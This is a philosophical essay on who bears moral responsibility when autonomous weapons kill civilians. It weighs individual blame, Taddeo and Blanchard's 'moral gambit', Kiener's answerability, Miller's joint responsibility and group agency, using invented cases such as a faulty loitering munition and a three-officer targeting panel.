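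Those who think individual responsibility is enough could borrow an account of blame from Devitt's *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, although Devitt accepts that organisations can be responsible too. On this account, people are to blame for a harm if their actions were a significant cause of it and were faulty. The fault may be intentional, reckless (they foresaw the harm and did nothing to prevent it) or negligent (they did not consider the probable consequences of their actions). They must also have known the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Misinformed people are not to blame unless their own conduct kept them from being properly informed.

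### A lieutenant and a faulty sensor

Suppose a lieutenant has orders to destroy rocket launchers that are shelling a town from a nearby road. She uses a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. Nobody can recall this model after launch. Her army has certified it, and its data sheet gives a 1 in 500 chance that it will mistake a civilian vehicle for a launcher. She expects twenty civilian vehicles to use the road during the flight. If all twenty pass under the munition, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (499/500)²⁰, or about 4 per cent. She considers this acceptable given the danger to the town. She also narrows the search area and picks the quietest hour.

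However, the munition's infrared sensor becomes unreliable in hot weather. The manufacturer's engineers found this in testing, but the army never heard about it. At that day's temperature, the munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a launcher, so the chance of at least one mistake among twenty such vehicles is 1 − (9/10)²⁰, or about 88 per cent. It hits a minibus and kills nine people.

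If we take "everything that follows" literally, the lieutenant is responsible for these deaths, but the argument from risk does not show that she is to blame for them. She knowingly took a risk of 4 per cent, and others had hidden from her that the risk was much larger. By Devitt's conditions she is not to blame, since she did not know the relevant facts, had not kept herself ignorant of them and could not stop the munition once it was in the air. She did know that certified weapons sometimes have hidden faults, but that is not enough for blame, because the same is true of every rifle and lorry, and all soldiers would then be to blame whenever their equipment failed.

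The lieutenant would share the blame if other units had reported strange attacks on hot days and she had ignored the reports. Certification does not fully excuse a user. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes software that learned in cities which behaviour is hostile and then flags ordinary civilian activity in the countryside. He attributes the failure to the human who relied on the software's certification without considering the context, not to the machine. This is convincing when the user can see the mismatch, but the lieutenant could not see it.

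Investigators may still examine only her conduct, because she is the person closest to the deaths. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the human operator of a complex automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who built it.

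Devitt applies this idea to armed forces. When soldiers harm civilians, the institution tends to blame "bad apples", who do so deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose institution has put them in an untenable position. A targeting system may push them towards agreeing with it, or leave them too little time and information to disagree. Society is then likely to punish them because it wants someone to be accountable. Some will also blame themselves more than they should and suffer *moral injury*, the psychological harm of feeling that one has done or taken part in something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs.

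Devitt's main example is a civilian case, in which an experimental self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had made the system less sensitive because its many alarms distracted the test drivers. The year before, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one. The operator was looking at her phone, and criminal liability fell on her alone. Devitt considers her "cooked", because researchers have known since the 1940s that people cannot pay attention for long to a machine that rarely requires them to act.

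But Devitt also acknowledges that the operator could have seen Herzberg and taken over if she had watched the road. Unlike the lieutenant, she had a chance to intervene. Intervening would have been difficult but possible, and she failed to do it, so it is reasonable to ask how much of the blame is hers.

### Tracing the fault upward

Individualists can accept all this and still hold that individual responsibility is enough. Saying that the lieutenant bears other people's blame implies that those other people are to blame. In the Uber case, somebody decided to remove the second crew member and somebody changed the sensitivity. In the minibus case, an engineer or a manager left the fault out of the report, and an official may have signed the certificate without asking whether the tests covered hot weather. These people are identifiable and could have acted differently, and each is to blame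 for their own conduct. Holding them responsible also explains why we should spare the lieutenant, and it directs sanctions at people who can prevent a repetition.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, likewise disputes that there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes. Filler goes further and argues that any such gap results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology itself. As people become less able to react during an attack, responsibility moves "upstream" to those who design the rules of engagement, set the constraints and authorise the weapon's use. If they cannot reliably understand a weapon in a given context, they must not use it there. Filler worries that leaders will use artificial intelligence as a "moral car wash", pleading ignorance while their subordinates take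 the blame. He sees a partial remedy in the detailed records that such systems can keep, because they can provide evidence for holding a commander to account.

Filler compares this to command at sea. A captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship negligently collides with another loses her command, because command is inseparable from responsibility. He also gives a different reason, that leaders are removed when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. Removing the captain because she must answer for whatever happens on her ship holds her accountable, but does not show that she deserves blame. She does deserve blame if she trained the crew badly, but somebody first has to establish that she did. An individualist who wants to blame the people at the top has to make the same kind of inquiry about each of them.

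Such inquiries may clear many senior officers. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard object that information loses detail as it moves up the chain of command, especially if an army uses autonomous weapons routinely and on a large scale. A general who approves hundreds of launches may know less about the weapon and the terrain than the lieutenant. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that better procedures could in principle solve this. An individualist might answer that the general is then to blame for not introducing those procedures, but this is fair only if the general had the authority to do so and some warning of the problem.

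The case is harder when nobody is at fault. Suppose the engineers hid nothing. The sensor and the targeting software each passed every test that could reasonably be expected, and the error appears only when both are used together at a certain altitude in hot, dusty air. The official asked the right questions, and the general restricted the weapon to remote roads. If the weapon still hits the minibus, tracing the fault upward leads only to people who did their jobs well.

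An individualist may call this an accident, and Sparrow agrees that nobody is to blame for some accidents. That answer is reasonable if such cases are rare, but if they are typical of weapons that learn and adapt, the individualist has conceded Sparrow's point. The individualist could instead argue that anyone who fields such a weapon knows it will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and has gambled that the result will be harmless.

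### Accepting responsibility in advance

Taddeo and Blanchard develop this alternative, which they call a "moral gambit". They think it would be unfair simply to blame an autonomous weapon's designers, developers and users for every outcome, because nobody can foresee everything the weapon may do. But these people can decide to go ahead anyway, hoping that nothing unintended happens and accepting responsibility if it does.

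To be "meaningful", this responsibility must be justified, fair and accepted. It is justified if the person acted intentionally and the action helped cause the outcome. It is fair if the person had enough information and understanding to consider the alternatives. The person must also accept praise or blame personally, as a judgment on their character, and not just as the holder of an office. Taddeo and Blanchard therefore reject Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check". They argue that it makes people responsible in name only and may turn them into scapegoats.

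These requirements rule out much ordinary military practice. Nobody can order someone else to take the gambit, and holding a particular job does not commit anyone to it. Officers take it only if they can freely choose whether to use the weapon. Armed forces must give them the means to choose well. Among other things, they should buy systems whose workings people can interpret, assess how predictable those systems are, train the decision-makers in the technology and justify each use as necessary. They should also audit the weapons and have a process for redress when something goes wrong.

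The lieutenant does not meet these conditions. She lacked crucial information and, as an officer under orders, may have had no real choice. Even if she had signed a statement accepting responsibility for whatever the munition did, it would be unfair to hold her to it.

Her munition also fails Taddeo and Blanchard's condition that the gambit be taken only with weapons whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure people, such as those meant to disable equipment. With lethal weapons, the person who takes the gambit is gambling with other people's lives, and being willing to take it does not make that permissible. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be attacked, but they can still expect that if the enemy kills them, it will be intentionally and not because of a lost bet. Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally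 unacceptable, so their individualist theory reaches much the same conclusion as Sparrow's about the weapons that matter most.

A defender of these weapons could return to Sparrow's comparison with artillery, whose crews also gamble with other people's lives. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves recognise that unpredictability is a matter of degree. A lethal autonomous weapon that searches a small, empty and well-known area might be more predictable than a howitzer. If so, accepting only the howitzer seems hard to justify.

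### Whether a declaration can create responsibility

The gambit works only if people can make themselves responsible by accepting responsibility. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener asks whether they can. We can give permission simply by saying so, and perhaps we can take on responsibility the same way.

Kiener argues, against Champagne and Tonkens, that this does not work for blame, because blame implies fault. If a commander is at fault, we can blame her whether or not she made a declaration, so the declaration is redundant. If she is not at fault, blame is unfitting and her declaration cannot change that, just as people do not become fitting objects of hatred by saying they deserve it. The criminal law does convict people of some offences without proof of fault, but Kiener points out that these are normally minor and carry little stigma, unlike the killing of civilians. Letting commanders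 choose each time whether to accept such liability would be fairer, but they might decline, which would leave the responsibility gap open.

The moral gambit faces a similar dilemma, even if Taddeo and Blanchard say that the fault lies in taking the gamble. If the gamble meets all their conditions, it is permissible, and it is unclear what the person did wrong. If it is impermissible, the person is to blame for taking it, regardless of what he or she accepted beforehand. The acceptance does not seem to affect blame in either case.

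Kiener thinks that a declaration can create *answerability*, a duty to explain what happened, which may bring further duties to apologise, to ask after the victims or to take precautions against a repetition. He compares it to promising, which also gives another person a new claim. Victims have an interest in being owed an answer, and someone who was involved can decide to owe them one, even after the event, but a stranger cannot and might insult them by trying.

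In many cases no declaration is needed. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver is answerable because he caused a kind of harm that he had a duty to guard against, even though he fulfilled this duty. It would be disrespectful to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. The parents can demand an answer, and "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough if everyone knows that he drove carefully.

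By this standard the lieutenant is answerable to the families of the people in the minibus, although she is not to blame. The engineers, testers and officials are also answerable if their actions helped cause the deaths and they had a duty to guard against them. Kiener therefore believes that artificial intelligence creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many of them. This supports the individualist as far as explanations are concerned. But the lieutenant can explain only why she chose that road and that hour, and the engineers only how they tested the sensor. If the munition failed because of how their decisions combined, none of them can explain the deaths alone.

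## Joint responsibility of analysts, operators and commanders

When several people's decisions combine to cause a death, each person can explain only their own part. Seumas Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, argues that they can still all be jointly responsible for the death itself. He considers this view individualist because only human beings bear the responsibility. He set out the theory in *Collective Moral Responsibility* (2006) and applies it to the people who use autonomous weapons in Miller (2025).

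### Joint action and collective ends

In Miller's theory, people are jointly responsible for what they do, or fail to do, in a *joint action*. His fullest recent definition is in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025). Suppose that A does x and B does y. They perform a joint action if and only if there is some end, e, for which the following holds:

1. A does x intentionally, and B does y intentionally.
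2. Each acts if and only if he or she believes that the other has acted, is acting or will act.
3. Both have e as an end, and each acts in order to realise it.
4. They truly and mutually believe that both are doing their parts, or have done or will do them.
5. They also truly and mutually believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

Roughly, people mutually believe something when each believes it, each believes that the others believe it, and so on. Condition 2 applies only to what people do in order to achieve the end. A removal worker who enjoys the exercise might lift his corner of a piano even if his colleagues didn't help, but he would not then be doing it to get the piano downstairs.

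Miller calls e a *collective end*. It exists only in the minds of individuals, but it differs from an ordinary goal because a single state of affairs fulfils it for all of them, and because each has it only if the others do. In his example, two soldiers see an armed drone attacking them and both fire at it. Destroying the drone would give both soldiers what they want, but either could shoot it down alone and would want to do so whatever the other wanted. Their shared end is therefore not a collective end, and they are not acting jointly. Removal workers do have a collective end, since none of them can move the piano alone.

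Participants in a joint action need not control each other, or even be confident that the others will do their part. In some joint actions, they merely hope that the others will. *Joint Epistemic Action* (Miller 2018) describes a team of detectives in which a forensics officer works out whose blood is on a murder victim and relies on colleagues for the rest of the inquiry. The officer need not intend that the others do anything in particular.

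Large organisations combine joint actions in layers. Miller's example is a cybersecurity department with separate teams for detecting threats, responding to attacks and repairing the faults that attackers exploit. Each team performs a joint action with its own end. Together, these actions form a larger joint action, whose end is to prevent an attack or limit its effects. An armed force can be described in the same way, with many more layers.

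### Answering for the whole outcome

According to Miller, each participant in a joint action is individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible with the others for the overall outcome. The idea seems to be that everyone acts for the sake of the same outcome and relies on the others to bring it about. A participant therefore cannot dismiss the outcome as somebody else's doing. Responsibility for the outcome is not divided among the participants. If four removal workers carry a piano downstairs, each is responsible for getting the whole piano down, rather than a quarter of it, but only jointly with the other three.

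Analysts, operators and commanders need not be responsible to the same degree. Miller allows that an operator acting on a commander's orders may have diminished responsibility. He also distinguishes being responsible for something from deserving praise or blame for it, so his claim that several people are jointly responsible for a death does not imply that any of them did wrong.

It is less clear how far this responsibility extends in an organisation with many layers. Skerker asks whether members of a group are responsible for their own acts, for the joint action of their immediate sub-group or for the large-scale action of the whole group, and how this depends on what they know and intend. A clerk who orders fuel for an air base contributes to every strike from that base. On Miller's definition, the clerk takes part in a particular strike only if he or she aims for that strike to succeed,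 not just for the war to go well, and has the required beliefs about the other participants.

### A drone strike by several people

Miller's main example involves a remotely piloted drone. A soldier reports that a man some distance away is digging and appears to be laying a homemade bomb. The drone flies over and sends its crew close-up video from several angles, which is more reliable than the soldier's sighting. The crew's analysts correctly judge that the man is a terrorist laying a bomb. The commander gives the order, and the operator fires, killing the man.

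Miller considers the killing a joint action by the soldier, the analysts, the commander and the operator. Some perform *epistemic* actions, which aim at knowledge, and others perform *kinetic* actions, such as firing a missile. The analysts are jointly responsible for correctly determining what the man is doing, and the operator is responsible for making sure the missile hits its target. But all of them are jointly morally responsible for killing the man. Miller thinks they presumably deserve praise, since they saved innocent lives.

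Institutional responsibility may be distributed differently from moral responsibility. The armed force's rules might make only the commander responsible for the killing, because the commander accepted the analysts' finding and gave the order. Miller treats this as a fact about the rules, which may be inadequate, and the analysts and operators are still morally responsible.

He then reduces the example to two people. Analyst determines from the video that the suspect is laying a bomb, and Operator fires because of that finding. Analyst's individual end is that Operator know what the suspect is doing, and Operator's is to kill him. Their collective end is that the suspect be killed if and only if he is known to be laying a bomb. Operator would not fire without Analyst's finding, and Analyst would not pass it on without knowing, or reasonably believing, that Operator would act on it.

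This last claim seems too strong for real analysts, who often have to report what they see whether or not anyone will shoot. Miller himself says elsewhere in the article that analysts should provide objective and independent findings. He could reply that interdependence is always relative to an end. The analyst might report the man for many reasons, but could report him *as a step towards this strike* only if somebody was going to carry it out.

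Suppose instead that the man is a farmer clearing a ditch, and Analyst, who is tired, mistakes his pipe for a bomb. Operator fires. Their collective end was to kill the man only if they knew that he was laying a bomb, so the farmer's death is contrary to that end. Their responsibility for it must therefore rest on something besides the shared aim. Miller extends joint responsibility to the foreseeable consequences of using force and to bad outcomes that people could have avoided. Both knew that the video might mislead them, so both are responsible for the death in Miller's sense. But if Operator had no reason to doubt Analyst's finding, it seems that only Analyst is to blame.

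### Replacing a participant with a machine

Miller thinks that if software took over the work of either Analyst or Operator, the joint action would not continue with the machine as one of its participants.

Part of his reason is that machines do not act in the full sense, because they have no beliefs or intentions and people program their ends into them. He therefore calls what they do "doings" and says they can exercise machine control but not human control. Human control requires understanding the moral significance of what one controls, being able to do otherwise, and responding to moral reasons as moral reasons. A machine can respond only to physical substitutes for these reasons. It might follow an instruction to shoot only at armed bipeds in light-blue uniforms with no other bipeds nearby, but it does not understand why it should spare the others.

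If machines did both jobs, they would also lack interdependence, because only one would depend on the other. The machine in Operator's place would fire only if the machine in Analyst's place had identified a bomber, but the analyst machine would identify him whether or not anything fired. Each would have only its own programmed end. Miller adds a puzzle about a weapon that fires only when two controllers pull the trigger. If each controller were a machine instructed to pull only after the other, neither would ever pull. Engineers could solve this by letting one machine control the other, but the two would then not be acting jointly. Two people can solve it by talking to each other, without either taking control.

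Miller concedes a little more to robots in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, where he considers two robots that load a piano onto a truck and adjust to each other's movements. Because each needs the other, he allows that they perform a "joint doing", which resembles a joint action. A person and a robot can also perform a joint doing if the same result achieves the person's goal and fulfils the robot's function. Miller still denies that a robot can be responsible for a joint doing, so only its human operators, designers and owners can be accountable.

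If a machine replaces Analyst, Operator loses the partner who shared responsibility for the targeting decision. If the machine mistakes the farmer's pipe for a bomb, nobody at the screen was careless. The people who might share responsibility with Operator are those who deployed the machine and decided how far to trust it. Each such replacement therefore moves part of the joint action from the attack to earlier decisions about design and deployment.

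### Humans in the loop

Miller distinguishes what a weapon can do from how people use it. A weapon that can find and attack targets without help may still be used in a way that requires human decisions. In his example, the system searches a large forest for camouflaged enemy vehicles, much faster than people could. When it proposes a target, an analyst checks close-up video of how the suspected soldiers behave. If the analyst confirms the target, the commander instructs the operator to lock the weapon onto the vehicle. The system then completes the attack, because it is better than a person at following a vehicle that dodges or shoots back.

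In this arrangement, the analyst and the commander jointly select the target, and the operator and the commander jointly initiate the attack. The commander takes part in both decisions and so has some individual responsibility for ensuring a just outcome. The analyst is responsible for the finding, since the commander does not dictate it, and must resist the temptation to simply accept what the machine proposes. The operator is also responsible, despite acting under orders, because operators freely choose to pull the trigger. Miller says they ought not to do so if, for example, the attack would be unlawful.

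Analysts, operators and commanders may also be jointly responsible for the results. Miller assumes that this use is morally permissible if it complies with the laws of war, and that armed forces should prefer it whenever it can do the job.

### Humans on the loop

But a human who must approve each attack may be too slow. Miller therefore accepts some on-the-loop weapons. He requires that the operator be able to shut the weapon down or take control, even though it will usually fight much less effectively under human control. Shutting it down must also leave the armed force no worse off than if nobody had switched the weapon to machine control.

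He describes three cases. In each of them, the commanders who jointly decided to deploy the weapon, and who jointly chose in advance what it may attack, are responsible for those decisions. The cases differ in what people can do once the attack has begun:

| Case | Can people judge each target? | What can they override? | Responsibility during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge each target | Yes, with enough time and information | Each choice of target and each use of force | The analyst, commander and operator answer for overriding or not overriding |
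| Mass attack | No, there are too many attackers | The weapon's whole response, before or after it starts | The operator, perhaps with the commander, answers for not overriding when required, or for overriding against procedure |
| Single fast attacker near civilians | No, there is too little time | The attack, but only by guessing | It rests mainly on the commanders' earlier decision |

Miller's article sometimes calls the last two cases "in-the-loop", but the conditions he gives for them describe on-the-loop weapons.

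When people have time to judge each target, on-the-loop use differs little from in-the-loop use. The weapon attacks unless someone intervenes, instead of waiting for approval, but the analyst, commander and operator can each still make an informed decision about every target. Their joint responsibility depends on whether they actually have enough time and information to do so.

Miller illustrates the mass attack with a warship defending itself against a squadron of manned aircraft at sea, where there are no civilians. Nobody could select the targets one by one fast enough, but he argues that morality does not require a separate judgment about each attacker in such a battle. The important decision is whether to start the response, and a person can still make it. That decision carries a risk, since the approaching aircraft might belong to an ally. The operator is also under pressure not to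 override the weapon, because shutting it down may leave the ship as it was before the weapon was switched on, unable to defend itself against this attack.

The single fast attacker is the hardest case. Miller mentions a kamikaze pilot or a suicide bomber about to deliver a massively destructive bomb to a city. Civilians nearby will probably suffer significant harm if the weapon fires, so morality requires an informed human judgment, but there is no time for one. Miller even supposes that the machine has probably misidentified its target. But if it is right, a huge number of people will die unless the weapon fires.

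Some invented figures illustrate the dilemma. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker is real, that the bomb would kill 10,000 people, and that firing would kill 50 people whether or not the attacker is real. Holding fire would lead to an average of 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 deaths, and firing would lead to 50. A commander who considered only these numbers would deploy the weapon, despite a 90 per cent chance of killing 50 people without saving anyone. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, and they would want much better odds before firing. Miller does not offer a formula. He says that the correct answer, if there is one, may vary between military settings, and that deployment could be justified. The commanders who jointly decide are responsible for what follows, including the consequences of not using the weapon.

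Earlier that year, Miller wrote a policy note for an international commission on military artificial intelligence, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025). It discusses only the mass attack and omits this case.

### Why he rejects weapons that nobody can override

Miller thinks that armed forces should never use lethal out-of-the-loop weapons, which nobody can control after activation. He argues that a person must remain in control because only human beings can understand moral principles and act on them. He also finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one.

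Sparrow points out that enemies can jam the link between operator and weapon. A munition that dives into a rocket launcher after losing contact with its operator may therefore be more useful to an army than one that aborts its attack. Wood would add that people can control such a weapon through the limits they set before launch.

Miller's own remarks about unpredictability also make the prohibition harder to defend. He does not think weapons should be banned merely because they learn and are therefore unpredictable. He says control is a matter of degree and may be sufficient if the weapon does not learn during the mission, has a small warhead and a short range, and operates where no civilians remain. A weapon without an override might meet all these conditions when used over trenches with no civilians nearby. The weapon that fires at a supposed suicide bomber near a crowd meets fewer of them,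 and its human supervisor can only guess whether to stop it. If Miller accepts this weapon because of the commanders' earlier decision, it is not obvious why such a decision could never be enough in the trenches.

### Joint duties and the liability of a unit

Miller suggests that armed forces could close some responsibility gaps by redesigning people's roles. Many of a role's duties are also moral duties that its holder did not have before. If commanders can foresee that their ship may face a mass attack, the navy can plan for it and make them jointly responsible in advance for deciding when to use the weapon. This gives them a joint prospective duty, and if they neglect it, they are jointly responsible afterwards. Miller describes this as a moral problem that leads to an institutional solution, which creates a new moral responsibility.

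In the forest example, the same approach could make the analyst, the operator and the commander jointly accountable for very bad outcomes they could have avoided, instead of giving each of them only a separate task. After sending the report, the analyst would also have a duty to correct the operator if the operator seemed to have misunderstood it.

Miller also says there could be grounds for holding a military unit criminally liable, in addition to its members. The unit would be liable because its members were jointly at fault, not because it is an agent in its own right. Their fault would also determine who counts as part of the unit, which could include people who only failed to stop others from contributing to the harm, or failed to report them. The punishment would depend largely on how serious the outcome was, for instance on how many people died because a weapon was out of human control.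 Some members could be punished more heavily than others, and commanders would normally be punished more heavily than their subordinates.

Miller's proposal is meant for outcomes that many people helped to cause, including through acts that would not normally be crimes in themselves. Suppose a munition has attacked the wrong vehicles on several hot days. One officer files the reports without reading them, another reads them but assumes the manufacturer already knows, and a third hears complaints and tells the crews to carry on. A prosecutor might be unable to convict any one of them for the next deaths. Under the proposal, the court could consider what they neglected together.

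The prosecution would still have to show that the unit's members were jointly at fault, and not only that each was a little careless. The convicted unit might not match any unit on the army's organisation chart. It might consist of three officers out of a battalion of six hundred, or include a technician from another base. Limiting the unit to culpable members protects soldiers who did nothing wrong. But if the court has to identify every culpable member anyway, convicting the unit may add little beyond a way to punish people whose individual acts were not crimes, and those people may reasonably object.

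### Whether distant designers take part

Miller says that designers and manufacturers share joint responsibility for a weapon's bad outcomes if they knew its behaviour would be unpredictable. It is less clear that their work is part of a joint action as he defines it.

He gives the example of the scientists and engineers who built the first atomic bombs, working with political leaders, military planners and aircrews. He treats all of them as contributing to one complex of joint activity aimed at winning a particular war. The scientists and engineers knew roughly what they were working towards and that others would complete the work, although they did not choose Hiroshima as the target.

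An engineer who improves an infrared sensor today may not know how it will be used. The manufacturer might sell it for rescue helicopters as well as munitions, and an army might first use it ten years later in a war that nobody expected. The engineer's ends don't depend on what a lieutenant in that war wants, and neither has any beliefs about the other. In *Joint Epistemic Action*, Miller says that someone can assist another person in this way without sharing that person's end or even knowing what it is. He calls this cooperation, but not joint action properly speaking.

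Many weapons engineers fall somewhere between these examples. A team might train targeting software for its own country's army, visit the crews and receive their reports after each exercise. The team and the crews could then share the goal of having the weapon hit launchers and spare civilian vehicles, and each would rely on the other to achieve it. If the army buys the same software from abroad and never contacts the developers again, the developers can hardly be acting jointly with its crews.

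Miller can also hold distant designers responsible if they released a weapon despite a danger they knew about or should have known about. That seems right for the engineers who hid the heat fault from the lieutenant, but it makes them responsible for their own conduct whether or not they acted jointly with her. This limits how far Miller's theory supports the argument that control requires collective responsibility. Joint responsibility fits a drone crew well, but the argument depends on it most in cases like the valley, where knowledge is spread among people who hardly know of each other.

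### What it adds to individual responsibility

Even for people who clearly act together, joint responsibility may be redundant. Szigeti (2015), in *Seumas Miller*, makes this objection to an earlier version of the theory, using Miller's example of two people who lift a large computer onto a truck. If one refuses to help, that person is individually responsible for the failure. If both refuse, each is responsible for refusing, and Szigeti sees nothing further for which they are jointly responsible.

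Miller describes a case in which two people try to lift a computer but are not strong enough, and holds that they are collectively responsible for failing. Szigeti doubts that people can be responsible for lacking strength, and suggests instead that the two fail because they cannot agree on how to lift it. But then each is individually responsible to the extent that his or her own stupidity or stubbornness prevented agreement. Similarly, if the farmer in the drone case died because Analyst was careless and Operator ignored a warning, we can blame each of them for that without mentioning a joint action.

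Szigeti thinks the case for joint responsibility is stronger when each contribution is tiny, or reasonable on its own. His example is global warming, where adding up everyone's responsibility for their own small contribution does not seem to account for the whole harm. He argues that Miller leaves it unclear how much responsibility each person bears in such cases. Miller says that individuals can be fully responsible for an outcome, jointly with others, even if their own contributions were neither necessary nor sufficient for it, but only partially responsible if they made a very small contribution alongside very many others over a long time. Szigeti replies that if people can be fully responsible for an outcome that did not depend on them, we no longer need joint responsibility to cover the whole harm.

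They also disagree about an example in which many thieves each steal one screw from a ship, which then sinks, killing people on board. Miller argues that a justified law could hold every thief fully responsible for the deaths, and that each might then also be fully morally responsible. Szigeti accepts that each thief is fully responsible for breaking the law, but argues that each would be just as guilty of that if nobody else had stolen a screw and the ship had stayed afloat. Szigeti therefore denies that the law makes each thief fully morally responsible for a sinking to which each contributed very little.

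This objection also applies to Miller's proposal to redesign military roles. A rule may require every officer to forward reports of strange attacks. An officer who ignores such a report is then responsible for breaking the rule, but not necessarily fully responsible for the deaths that follow. The rule has a stronger effect if it gives several officers a duty that none can fulfil alone, such as confirming together before each launch that they have pooled what they know. If they never meet, each can still say that the others would not have come, but their joint duty remains unfulfilled. An individualist would ask who failed to call the meeting. Sometimes one officer clearly should have, but when several could have called it equally well, it seems more accurate to say that they failed together.

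The drone crew poses the opposite difficulty, because every contribution was necessary. Operator would not have fired without Analyst's finding, and there would have been no shot without Operator. Each could have prevented the death, so we may be able to hold each individually responsible for it. Blomberg and Hindriks, in *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, ask whether it matters morally that people act together rather than interact strategically, merely taking each other's behaviour into account. Suppose an informer sells the crew the man's location and does not care what they do with it. The informer foresees the killing and may be responsible for it, but is not trying to bring it about. Analyst is trying to bring it about, provided the man is a bomber. Joint action therefore explains why the killing is part of Analyst's own project, even though Analyst never touches a weapon.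 But it does not show that anyone is responsible for the death who would not otherwise be.

In his 2025 article, Miller calls collective responsibility "potentially helpful" for the problem of the responsibility gap, rather than indispensable, and says that "arguably" there is no moral gap. In his policy note he denies outright that there is a moral gap, but allows that there may be a legal one. His reasoning in both is close to the individualists' argument from knowingly taking a risk, except that he also holds others who knew of the danger jointly responsible. An individualist could hold only the people who deploy the weapon responsible.

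It also leaves the question of blame open. In the version of the minibus case where nobody was at fault, the general and the lieutenant may be jointly responsible for the deaths in Miller's sense, since they took the risk together. But Miller separates responsibility from blame, so their joint responsibility does not meet Sparrow's demand for someone a court could fairly punish.

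## The military unit as a responsible agent

In Miller's theory, a military unit is liable only because its members were jointly at fault. Other philosophers think an organised group can be to blame in its own right, even when none of its members is. If they are right, a battalion or an army might be the fitting target of blame that Sparrow could not find among the programmers, the officer and the machine.

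People already blame organisations in this way. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing the risk of infection. Doctors, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but each may deserve only a little blame because they contributed little, worked under pressure or understood only part of what was happening. These small amounts of blame do not seem to match the harm. The prime minister and the head of the health service in England apologised on behalf of the state and the service. Storrs-Fox thinks that such organisations are agents, and that only the state was fully culpable. Oimann's survey of the debate about autonomous weapons similarly holds that in ordinary cases of many hands, the group is the responsible agent.

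### What makes a group an agent

Not every group qualifies. People waiting at a bus stop have no way of deciding anything together. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation is different because it has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organisational chart and policies on how to take decisions. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, draws on French and others to explain how a collective can meet three conditions that we normally apply to people:

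- control: it can put options before itself, compare them, choose one and carry it out;
- intention: it represents how the world is and how it should be, and acts to bring the two together;
- knowledge: it has a concept of harm and can tell which of its options would cause harm.

A battalion plausibly meets all three conditions. Its staff prepare and compare several plans, the commander chooses one, and the companies carry it out. Its orders contain an aim and a description of the enemy, which the staff update as reports arrive. Its rules of engagement and its method for estimating civilian casualties give it a working concept of harm. The battalion can keep all these features even if everyone in it is replaced.

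Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, likewise counts states and some other formal organisations as "institutional moral agents" because they can deliberate, reflect on their actions and act on the result. These capacities make it reasonable to give such organisations duties beforehand and to blame them afterwards. She thinks no existing machine has these capacities.

An individualist like Narveson could answer that this is only a manner of speaking, because the staff compare the plans and the commander chooses, which leaves nothing for the battalion itself to do. The best-known reply is an example in which a group reaches a decision that every member rejects.

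### Three officers and three questions

The example is called the *discursive dilemma* and comes from the philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates it with people who judge job candidates by several criteria, but it works just as well with a military strike.

Suppose an army may use an autonomous weapon against a compound only if a panel of three officers answers "yes" to three questions. Is the compound a lawful target? Is it certainly the compound that the enemy is using? Is the expected harm to civilians proportionate, meaning not excessive compared with the military advantage? The panel decides each question separately by majority vote.

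| Officer | Lawful target? | Identity certain? | Harm proportionate? | Own view of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal adviser | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Intelligence officer | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Weapons officer | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Panel | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Strike goes ahead |

Each officer answers "no" to one question and therefore opposes the strike. But each question passes by two votes to one, so the strike goes ahead. If the officers had voted on the strike itself, they would have rejected it unanimously.

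A panel that has to justify its decisions has good reason to vote on the questions separately, because its answers need to fit together. If it recorded that the target was lawful, the identity certain and the harm proportionate, and then refused to strike, it could not justify the refusal from its own record. To be consistent, it must sometimes take a position that none of its members holds. Pettit concludes that no individual officer can be responsible for the strike, since they all opposed it.

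This conclusion seems too quick. Every "yes" in the table was decisive. If the legal adviser had voted "no" on lawfulness, that question would have failed by two votes to one, which would have blocked the strike. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each officer therefore has a full causal share in the strike. The officers have a reasonable excuse for not blocking it this way, because they would have had to vote dishonestly. However, any of them could also have said that the strike was wrong, and the other two would have agreed. The officers are blameless only if something stopped them from saying so, such as a secret ballot, separate offices or a rule against discussing the overall decision.

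### When a commander decides

Armed forces do not normally vote on attacks, but the dilemma can still arise because a division of labour can produce the same result as a vote. Suppose a commander asks each officer only about his or her own field: the legal adviser about lawfulness, the intelligence officer about identity, and the weapons officer, who estimates the damage, about proportionality. As the table shows, each honestly answers "yes". The commander then orders the strike, although everyone who advised on it thinks it is wrong.

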